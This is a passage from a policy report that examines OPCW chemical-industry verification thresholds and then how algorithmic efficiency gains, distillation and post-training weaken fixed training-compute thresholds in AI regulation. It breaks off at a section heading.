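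In 1999, states used the simplified procedure to change the Verification Annex, relaxing the advance-notice rule for tiny medical shipments of one Schedule 1 toxin. Because that change removed a burden, it is a weak precedent for a change that would give companies more work.

### The 2019 additions to Schedule 1

Changes to the lists of chemicals always go through the simplified procedure, so members don't have to argue about whether they are technical. Members first used it for this purpose after the attack on Sergei Skripal in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a proposal on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*. Russia submitted another, and the Conference adopted both in November 2019. The Director-General said the annex had never changed before, China Daily reported. The additions took effect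 in June 2020.

Under Article XV, a proposal goes to the Conference only if there is an objection to the Council's recommendation. So the changes met opposition even after a nerve-agent attack. Still, the first proposal became a decision in only about 13 months.

The additions also lowered the declaration thresholds for those chemicals. When an unlisted phosphorus compound moves to Schedule 1, the threshold for making it for research drops by a factor of 300,000, from 30 tonnes to 100 grams a year.

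This method suits poisons that have almost no legitimate use. For a cancer drug, the Schedule 1 production limits would rule out most commercial manufacture. States could put potent drugs on Schedule 2 or 3 instead, but they would have to name each one, and companies keep inventing more.

### What happened to the Board's advice

The OPCW's *Response by the Director-General to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (June 2018) answers the Board's report of that year and lists three earlier recommendations that nobody had taken forward: exempting some plants that make unlisted chemicals, reassessing the product codes used to select sites, and revising the thresholds for certain plants. The Director-General had already drawn states' attention to them in August 2015.

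He suggested that the Review Conference in November 2018 might consider all three in a larger review of industry verification, which could also look at selecting plants by risk. He did not propose a new figure. The Secretariat would take proposals to the industry cluster. Neither that Review Conference nor the next one, in 2023, agreed on a final document.

In July 2018 the Board's secretary briefed the industry cluster. *Scientific Advisory Board Recommendations to the Fourth Review Conference* (Forman, 2018), the slide deck, lists thresholds and exemptions only as questions. The cluster was still divided over whether "produced by synthesis" includes biological processes. The Director-General noted that states still differed in how they declared plants using these processes, and that some had neither answered a 2016 survey nor presented their views.

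The subject has stayed on the agenda since then. According to the OPCW's annual report, the cluster discussed biological processes and highly active pharmaceutical ingredients in 2024. The report mentions no decision. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) suggests a workshop to provide a scientific basis for "ongoing discussions" about adapting the lists of chemicals and about related matters such as declaration thresholds.

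The OPCW's *Medium-Term Plan of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons 2025–2028* (2025) offers the broadest opportunity for change. One of its objectives is to help member states comprehensively review industry verification and adjust it if they wish. A review of the whole system would let states bargain, for example by exempting soap makers in return for adding makers of potent drugs. But the plan commits only the Secretariat, and states may still fail to agree.

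### The cost of a longer list

At the end of 2024, 4,441 sites making unlisted chemicals were eligible for inspection, and the OPCW had inspected 137 such sites that year. The average chance of inspection is one number divided by the other:

yearly chance of inspection = inspections ÷ eligible sites = 137 ÷ 4,441 = 3.1 per cent

At that rate, a site can expect an inspection about once every 32 years. If a lower threshold doubled the number of eligible sites and the OPCW did not increase the number of inspections, the average wait would grow to 65 years.

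| Case | Eligible sites | Inspections a year | Chance in one year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4,441 | 137 | 3.1% | 27% |
| 200 more sites | 4,641 | 137 | 3.0% | 26% |
| Twice as many sites | 8,882 | 137 | 1.5% | 14% |
| Twice as many sites and a fifth more inspections | 8,882 | 165 | 1.9% | 17% |

The table treats all sites as equally likely to be chosen each year. In practice the OPCW weights the selection, and a site it has already inspected should be chosen less often.

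Adding 200 well-chosen sites would barely affect the others, while adding thousands would seriously weaken the deterrent. Without a count of small, potent plants, governments cannot tell how many sites a new threshold would add. National authorities could provide that count through a confidential survey before anyone proposed a change.

More money would not solve the problem everywhere, because the treaty caps the number of these inspections in each country. If a country at the maximum of 20 a year went from 340 listed sites to 680, a site's average chance of inspection in a given year would fall from 5.9 per cent to at most 2.9 per cent, however many inspectors the OPCW employed.

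States could avoid this dilution by lowering only the declaration threshold. The OPCW already has declarations for 176 sites that make unlisted chemicals but fall below the inspection threshold. If states also declared small drug plants, the OPCW would know where they were and could use that information if a suspicion arose later. But the plants would have paperwork and no routine visits, so the threat of inspection would not deter anyone from misusing them.

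### Who would pay, and who objects

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic, and had recovered only to 200 by 2024. The OPCW (2025) approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 in its budget decision for those years. The 2026 budget is about €83 million, of which €33 million is for verification.

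Even the smaller number soon looked doubtful. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), delivered in March, warned that worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from completing the year's plan. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that by November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share. *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026), from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, said that part of the OPCW's work would freeze from 1 December.

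Governments that want more inspections mostly want to return to an earlier level. India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement on the budget, argues that 241 inspections would be a restoration, not an increase. It also welcomes a budget with no nominal growth and asks for administrative savings. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (March 2026) also supports a return to 241 and welcomes the industry cluster's work on verification. Neither position provides for thousands of additional sites.

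A lower threshold would also mean more work for national authorities. The UK's authority already contacts about 350 organisations a year to collect data, according to the government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The authority would have to find and advise many small companies as well.

Industry's views on lower thresholds are harder to find in public, but its interests are fairly clear. Small firms would take on extra paperwork and might give away more than large ones. A competitor learns little from a rough output range for a complex with dozens of products, but could learn from a single-product firm's range how well that product is selling. Contract manufacturers also have their customers' secrets to protect.

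The treaty offers companies some reassurance, because states cannot use the simplified procedure to change the general principles for handling confidential information or the rules that protect it during inspections. But companies must also trust the OPCW to keep their data safe. The Director-General said in March 2026 that the OPCW had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the Council's previous session, and that a successful attack could expose confidential information.

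### Lower thresholds for some products, exemptions for others

The most direct remedy would be to lower the threshold for selected product groups, such as very potent drug substances and toxins. This would cover honest companies that make these products in small amounts, without affecting most of the chemical industry.

Any such threshold would still be based on weight and would leave out some capable plants. At 100 kg a year, it would cover the production of 204 kg of a cancer drug candidate at Lilly's 2017 facility but not the 24 kg of prexasertib that the company had made in fume hoods, although the skills and precautions involved were fairly similar. States would also need to define "very potent". They could borrow from the categories that drug companies use to protect workers, but these rank how dangerous a substance is to handle, which is only part of its relevance to weapons.

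States could instead exempt the least relevant plants, which would free inspections for the rest without a larger budget. If they exempted a fifth of the eligible sites, the yearly chance of inspection for the others would rise from 3.1 to 3.9 per cent, the same increase that 34 extra inspections would achieve. But exemptions would not add any small plants to the list, and somebody would have to notice if an exempt plant changed its products.

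Weighting the product codes differently in the selection would cost even less. It would send inspectors to plants that are more relevant, but only among those already on the list. Lower thresholds and exemptions complement each other, and states may find them easier to accept as a package.

### Declaring equipment instead of output

Output can also be a poor measure for very large plants. The Board has asked whether it is technically feasible to monitor Schedule 3 chemicals accurately when companies make more than 100,000 tonnes a year. At 100,000 tonnes, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 1,000 tonnes, five times the inspection threshold.

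States could declare what a site is equipped to do by reporting whether it has high-containment areas, can switch between products and runs continuous lines. An equipment declaration would cover a potent-drug plant even if it made very little or stood idle. It would also stay accurate longer than a tonnage figure, since a factory's output changes every year but its main equipment usually does not.

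Deciding what counts is difficult. Hospital pharmacies and university laboratories also use high containment, and a broad definition could cover a great many of them. For flow reactors, volume alone would not be enough. Equipment alone also does not determine a plant's relevance. When the Board's advisers wanted a study of whether bio-based plants could be converted to make chemicals of concern, the Director-General replied that this would be difficult without considering each plant's purpose, capacity and products.

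A few yes-or-no questions would reveal much less than drawings or a full equipment list, and might be enough for the OPCW to sort plants by relevance. A voluntary trial in several countries would not require an amendment and would show how many sites the questions covered. Of the possible replacements for tonnage, these questions come closest to giving the OPCW the information it wants.

### Trade records

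A small plant still needs ingredients, and states already declare their imports and exports of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals. Comparing these declarations could reveal an unusual buyer or a shipment that never reached its declared destination, whatever the size of the receiving plant.

The records are not yet good enough for this. For 2023, states declared 1,613 transfers between members, 807 of them above the declaration threshold. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of those 807, or 70 per cent, involving 89 countries. Errors on this scale could easily hide a real diversion. Trade in Schedule 3 chemicals alone came to about 569,000 tonnes, so a missing tonne would be less than two parts in a million of that trade.

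Even perfect trade records would leave out sales within a country and most chemicals outside the schedules. Correcting the records is still worthwhile because it requires no new treaty rule and would not add any plants to the inspection list.

### Audits of national authorities

The OPCW could also check whether each government knows about the small plants in its country and supervises them. A United Nations agency does something similar in aviation, auditing how well states oversee safety. OPCW auditors might ask a national authority how it finds companies, what powers it has and what it does when a declaration is late or wrong.

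Evidence from 2024 suggests that such checks would find problems. Only 76 of the 102 states that submitted declarations of past activities that year met the deadline. The OPCW recommended adding information to declarations after 108 of its 200 industry inspections, and declaration errors led to three inspections at sites that turned out to be ineligible.

An audit could cover hundreds of small plants at once without collecting secrets from any of them. It would work best in countries with honest but overstretched officials. It would do little against a government that was running a weapons programme, since that government would be answering the auditors' questions. The Convention does not currently require states to let outsiders grade their officials, so states would also have to agree to this.

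### Combining everything known about a state

The Board has also recommended that the OPCW combine all relevant information instead of judging each declaration separately. Analysts might compare a country's declarations with its trade records, past inspections and scientific publications. A plant below every threshold would then attract attention if several details were inconsistent.

The Director-General agreed in 2018 that this approach would make declarations more complete and reduce discrepancies. He added that the OPCW would first have to review its structure and abilities, and assess how far states had implemented the Convention.

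Development of the necessary tools has been slow. At the end of 2024 the modernisation of the OPCW's main system for industry data was about 40 per cent complete, and work on part of a new analytics platform had stopped because of other priorities. In 2025 the OPCW introduced an AI-supported system that scans scientific publications, patents and news for relevant technology, but it is meant to follow trends and test equipment, not to assess countries.

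Combined analysis has the best chance of revealing a state that uses several small plants for one purpose. It is much less likely to reveal a single laboratory that buys little and publishes nothing. It also depends on judgement, and a government singled out may suspect political motives. States would need to agree in advance which sources analysts could use, and an accused government would need a chance to explain.

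### Export controls on equipment

Some governments also control exports of production equipment. The main forum for this is the Australia Group, in which more than 40 countries and the European Union coordinate their licensing of chemicals, biological materials and equipment that could contribute to weapons. Its list of chemical plant equipment was developed around conventional items such as reaction vessels, pumps and valves. It is not clear from public sources how far members have adapted the list to small flow reactors.

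Adapting the list would be hard because laboratories and drug companies worldwide buy these reactors for ordinary work. A broad control would produce many licence applications and few useful warnings, and it could not cover reactors that people make themselves. A narrow control would need frequent revision as designs changed. Members also use "catch-all" rules, which let them require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows or has been told that it may be for a weapons programme. These rules can cover a flow reactor of any size, but they depend on somebody suspecting the buyer.

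## How do efficiency gains weaken fixed thresholds for AI training compute?

Governments that want to regulate the most capable AI models also need something they can count. Most have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a different unit, which measures how many operations a machine performs each second.

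For the usual kind of language model, a common rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments therefore use compute as a proxy for capabilities and risks. This is reasonable because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. It also keeps the burden on industry low, since only a few companies can afford the largest runs, and each attempts only one or two a year.

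A developer also knows early how much compute a model's training will use. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites the recitals of the EU's AI Act, which say that training takes so much planning that developers should know before they finish whether they will cross the threshold. A regulator can then act before the model is in use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that compute is a more objective measure than a direct judgement of risk.

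A compute threshold is a compromise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides developers into two groups, and that policymakers must balance what deserves scrutiny against what they can measure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a compute threshold works only if developers report their compute reliably, if the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and if it keeps doing so as the field advances. The paper considers all three assumptions doubtful. Efficiency gains mainly undermine the third.

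### The thresholds in late 2026

The EU has the most detailed rules. *Article 51* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Its developer must then assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control over the model. Commission guidelines use a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide which models count as general-purpose. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

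In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since used the same figure in their own laws. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. All three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

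| Rule or proposal | Training compute | Effect above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | Basic duties, such as technical documentation | In force |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | In force |
| California and New York laws | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reporting, with more duties for large developers | Enacted |
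| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reports to the US government | Revoked |
| Draft bill circulating in Congress | 10²⁵ FLOP | Treatment as a frontier model | Draft, October 2026 |
| Proposed international agreements | 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP | Licensing or monitoring | Proposals by researchers |
| Proposed international agreements | 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP | Prohibition | Proposals by researchers |

The international figures come from *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals. Only four specify thresholds, and these vary widely. Under the strictest proposal, governments would monitor training above 10²² FLOP and ban it above 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. Two others would ban training only above 10²⁷.

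Some of the proposals also limit processing speed. A computing cluster running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needs about 116 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, so a speed limit controls how soon a developer could reach the limit on total compute. It also gives inspectors hardware to look for.

### Who can move the line

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can block a delegated act, but it does not need their approval.

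The Commission has been slow to use this power. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare their own companies. Experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed itself, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, still contains the figure of 10²⁵.

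In California, only the legislature can change the definition of a frontier model, though from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change it. New York's threshold is also set in a statute that its legislature can amend. The fate of the executive order shows that an easily issued threshold may also be easy to abolish.

### How a fixed line loses force

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Developers raise it with better model designs, training methods and data. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every *h* months. A capability that once took an amount *C* then needs, after *t* months:

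compute needed = *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Take a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today, and let *h* be 8 months. After 24 months the requirement has halved three times:

10²⁵ × 2^(−24/8) = 10²⁵ ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A developer could then train an equally capable model with an eighth of the compute and stay well below the EU's threshold. To keep covering that capability, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to 1.25 × 10²⁴. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the current threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Using an eighth of the compute would reduce that to a few million, even if the price of computing did not change.

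Lowering the threshold works only while regulators can still detect the computers used for training. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers will eventually be able to train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters, and that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough.

The formula gives a rough estimate of when a single card could supply the compute needed for a capability within a year. A card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would complete about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. If the compute needed starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and halves every 8 months, it would fall to that level in nearly eight years. The real date would probably be later, because one card has too little memory to train a large model efficiently.

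### How fast efficiency has improved

The 8-month figure in the example comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) restate the study's main result, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.83-fold a year. They also cite later work suggesting that the 22,000 figure may be about ten times too high, because efficiency and compute rose together in the historical data and are hard to separate.

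Gundlach and colleagues then looked for the source of the gains by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, those tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after allowing generously for better data and other changes they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale.

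They found most of the missing progress by training models of different sizes. After 2017, most developers of language models replaced the LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text one step at a time, with the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

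Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, the researchers estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold:

- The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- A better balance between the size of the model and the amount of training data contributed 3.7.
- Improvements that help equally at every scale contributed about 2.6.

Multiplying these factors gives the total, apart from rounding. The first two account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same. The estimate is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain each year. Over the whole period, it is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate.

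*The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The choice of rate makes a large difference to a threshold:

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Halving time | Compute needed after 24 months, starting from 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11.2 months | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.83-fold | 8 months | 1.25 × 10²⁴ |
| *The Closing Window*, lowest estimate | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
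| *The Closing Window*, highest estimate | 60-fold | 2 months | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

After two years, the EU's threshold would be about four times too high at the slowest of these rates and 3,600 times too high at the fastest. At the fastest rate, the model might not count as general-purpose under the EU's 10²³ guideline.

### Why one rate may not fit every developer

If efficiency gains depend on scale, a single halving time is misleading. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny training run, algorithms may have become only 20 times as efficient over the period. Hardware improved more than that. The headline figures would therefore greatly overstate how much small developers gained from new algorithms.

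The measured rate of improvement also depends on the starting point. In one of the study's calculations, the same series of models improves by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. A regulator needs to know how much less compute it will take to match today's models, starting from today's methods, and a rate measured against the methods of 2012 may not show this.

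These findings have limits. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the estimate for 2023 extends a trend far beyond the tests. The study did not test changes in training data, and it stops at 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on newer training methods. It supports the case against applying one rate everywhere more strongly than it supports any particular replacement.

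*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales, and uses an extreme case to show what this could mean:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the best algorithms and *T* is training compute, on suitable scales. Because min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two, better algorithms help only a developer with enough compute to use them. Once *A* exceeds *T*, capability equals *T*² and raising *A* further has no effect. As algorithms improved, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall only until it reached the square root of that capability. A threshold would therefore lose some, but not all, of its force.

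The same paper also gives a less comforting explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because their budgets were growing and they were looking for such algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute could also slow algorithmic progress. But if the less comforting explanation is right, researchers working under a cap might turn to methods that save compute at smaller scales, which would make the threshold less effective. Past data cannot easily show which explanation is right, because budgets have grown throughout the period.

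### Faster progress at Anthropic

The historical rates may already be out of date. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. METR staff examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

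*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the baseline ran from March 2024 to October 2025. The result is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its staff had found most informative.

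A doubling of overall progress implies a larger change in algorithmic efficiency. Researchers often combine compute and algorithms into "effective compute", which METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines as the increase in compute that would have produced the same improvement with the older algorithms. If a developer doubles its compute and halves the compute its algorithms need, effective compute grows fourfold.

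Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if effective compute grows twice as fast while spending on compute follows its old trend, the algorithms must account for all the extra growth. Let *s* be the share of the earlier growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, that came from algorithms. Their contribution must rise from *s* to 1 + *s*, so:

speed-up in algorithmic progress = (1 + *s*) ÷ *s*

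Algorithmic progress must now be 3 times as fast as before if algorithms used to account for half the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they accounted for two thirds. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times.

In the earlier example, this would shorten the halving time from 8 months to about 3. After two years, a capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would need only about 2 × 10²² to 6 × 10²², less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

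That figure is only an illustration. METR measured how fast one company's best models were improving, while a threshold's effectiveness depends on how much compute anyone needs to reproduce an older capability. Companies also keep many of their methods secret, so a small firm may have to wait some time for the same gains. Anthropic, for example, told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers.

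### Ways around the count

A capable model can stay below a threshold even if training becomes no more efficient. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation, fine-tuning and splitting a training run so that no single party has to report all of it among the ways this can happen. The regimes it examines rely on developers' own figures, and none has an independent technical way to check them.

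**Distillation** means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can acquire much of the stronger model's skill with far less compute. Suppose a company uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model, and another developer then uses that model's answers to train a smaller one with 10²⁴. The smaller model is below the EU's threshold if the regulator counts only its own training, though it could not exist without a model above the threshold. Distillation therefore spreads capabilities that a developer has already reached with much more compute. A regulator that supervises the original developer may learn what the large model can do, but not who has copied its abilities.

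Post-training is further training that adapts a finished model, for example to follow instructions or solve problems step by step. California's law adds this compute to the total. The case is harder when one company modifies another's model. Under EU guidelines, the modifying company normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

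This rule spares thousands of companies that make small adjustments, but a little well-chosen training may change a model's abilities more than a lot of routine training. The strictest proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* includes a separate ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of what the EU rule would permit in this example.

**Run-time compute**, or inference compute, is what a model uses to answer a question or carry out a task. Reasoning models use more of it to work through a problem before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in initial training compute, though each answer costs much more. By that estimate, a reasoning model that took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train could match a conventional one that took 2 × 10²⁵.

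Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and improved two to three times as fast as other models. But developers increased run-time compute and changed post-training in the same few months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none imposes duties based on run-time compute. A developer can improve a model's results by running it for longer, or by running many copies, without adding to the total that counts toward the threshold. The threshold is then a poor guide to what a company can do with its model, and it does not measure how much computing power the company uses to run it.

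### Growing budgets push the other way

Since developers are also spending much more, a fixed threshold covers more models each year. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months and has grown by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. At that rate, a developer that trains with 10²⁴ FLOP today would reach 10²⁵ in 20 months.

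In 2024 the European Commission counted only a handful of companies with models above the EU's compute threshold. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably exceed it in the following months. The largest models already far exceed it. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post, speculates that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ FLOP to train its Mythos model, a hundred times the threshold. Anthropic has not published a figure.

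Critics see this as a threat to smaller companies. In October 2026 the technology investor David Sacks objected that a draft bill in Congress with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

So there are good arguments both for lowering the threshold and for raising it, and they rest on different ideas of its purpose. If the aim is to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, regulators must lower the line as that ability becomes cheaper. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, they must raise it as budgets grow. Over two years, with an 8-month halving time and a 6-month doubling time for budgets, the two approaches end up far apart:

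| Purpose of the threshold | Change over 24 months | New threshold, starting from 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the same capability | Divide by 8 | 1.25 × 10²⁴ |
| Cover the same position relative to the leaders | Multiply by 16 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

The EU threshold is mainly meant to track the most advanced models. The European Commission describes models with systemic risk as those among the most advanced "at that point in time", or with an equivalent impact, and expects the set to change as technology advances and society adapts. A model that counts as risky one year may therefore escape the extra duties later without becoming any less capable. This is defensible if society has learned to cope with what the model can do, for example by fixing the software flaws it could exploit, but harder to defend if the danger does not diminish with time.

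### The leaders gain too

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that efficiency gains have two effects. An access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect lets each developer get more from the compute it already has. Small developers do not necessarily catch up, because the companies with the most compute also benefit from the performance effect. Those companies are likely to reach new and possibly dangerous capabilities first.

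If efficiency improves eightfold, a small developer with 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP can do what used to take 10²⁵ FLOP, while a leader with 10²⁶ FLOP can do what would have taken 8 × 10²⁶. The leader still has 80 times as much compute. If better algorithms help more at large scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the gap in capability may grow.

A threshold set high enough to cover only the leaders can therefore remain useful for discovering new dangers. A regulator that watches the largest training runs should see a dangerous capability there before developers with less compute can reach it, and can use the interval to prepare. At the 8-month halving time, a capability that takes a leader 10²⁷ FLOP would take another developer 10²⁵ FLOP after about 53 months. If the halving time fell to 3 months, the interval would shrink to about 20 months.

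*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies may keep new algorithms, data and hardware methods to themselves, which would lengthen the time other developers need to catch up. But it also says smaller developers should keep catching up in the long run as long as the field shares some of its progress. Distillation and leaks could help them catch up sooner. The argument also assumes that the leader tests its models well and reports the results to the regulator, and a compute threshold alone guarantees neither.

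### Revising the number

The simplest remedy is to update the threshold regularly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that regulators need the power to do this quickly, and gives the EU's delegated acts as an example. The Commission's record suggests that this power alone is not enough. A deadline for reviewing the threshold would help, because officials would then have to explain a decision to leave it unchanged.

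Annual revision keeps the error manageable if efficiency improves at the historical rate. The compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 2.8 between revisions if it halves every 8 months, but by a factor of 16 if it halves every 3 months, which would leave the threshold badly out of date for much of the year. Frequent changes also make planning difficult for developers, whose training runs may last months. A revision schedule doesn't determine whether the threshold should be raised or lowered, so lawmakers would need to state the threshold's purpose in the law.

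### A threshold relative to the frontier

Lawmakers could instead set the threshold at a fraction of the largest known training run, such as one tenth. If the largest run took 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁶, and it would rise as the largest run grew. The number of regulated companies would stay fairly small, which would address much of Sacks's objection.

To set a relative threshold, the regulator would have to know the size of the largest training run, which companies have commercial reasons to keep secret. It would also have to publish the threshold in advance so that other developers could tell whether they were covered. More importantly, a relative threshold rises while the compute needed for a given dangerous capability falls, so models with that capability drop out of the rules sooner than they would under a constant figure. A relative threshold suits a law about new and unknown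 risks better than one about a specific risk such as help with weapons.

### Testing what models can do

Capability tests measure a model's abilities directly, without using training compute as a proxy. A model that passes a test of hacking skill, for example, has that skill however much compute went into it, so the result already reflects efficient algorithms, distillation and post-training. The result can also reflect run-time compute if testers allow the model a realistic amount.

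But testing every model would be expensive, and a model can be tested only after at least some of its training, when the developer may already have spent the money and created the risk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also argues that tests can miss failures nobody thought to look for. Measuring compute doesn't reveal those failures either, but the paper prefers it because regulators can quantify compute and intervene early.

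The EU already partly combines the two approaches. Article 52 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lets a provider whose model is above the threshold argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of business users. This power is the Act's best protection against efficiency gains, because the Commission can act on a small but dangerous model without first changing the threshold. Somebody still has to notice the model, which is less likely if its developer is small or keeps it private.

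*Beyond Training* similarly treats compute as a useful first screen that cannot govern what happens after training. Crossing a low threshold could require a brief report and standard tests, and the heavier duties would depend on the results. An error in the threshold would then matter less. Setting it too low would make some harmless developers run unnecessary tests, but a dangerous model could still go untested if it were too high, so even a first screen would need regular revision.

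Some companies have also adopted thresholds based on how fast AI is advancing. Anthropic's safety policy has one that applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic amended the filing on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A regulator could use a similar measure as a signal to review its compute thresholds early.

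### Rules for companies instead of models

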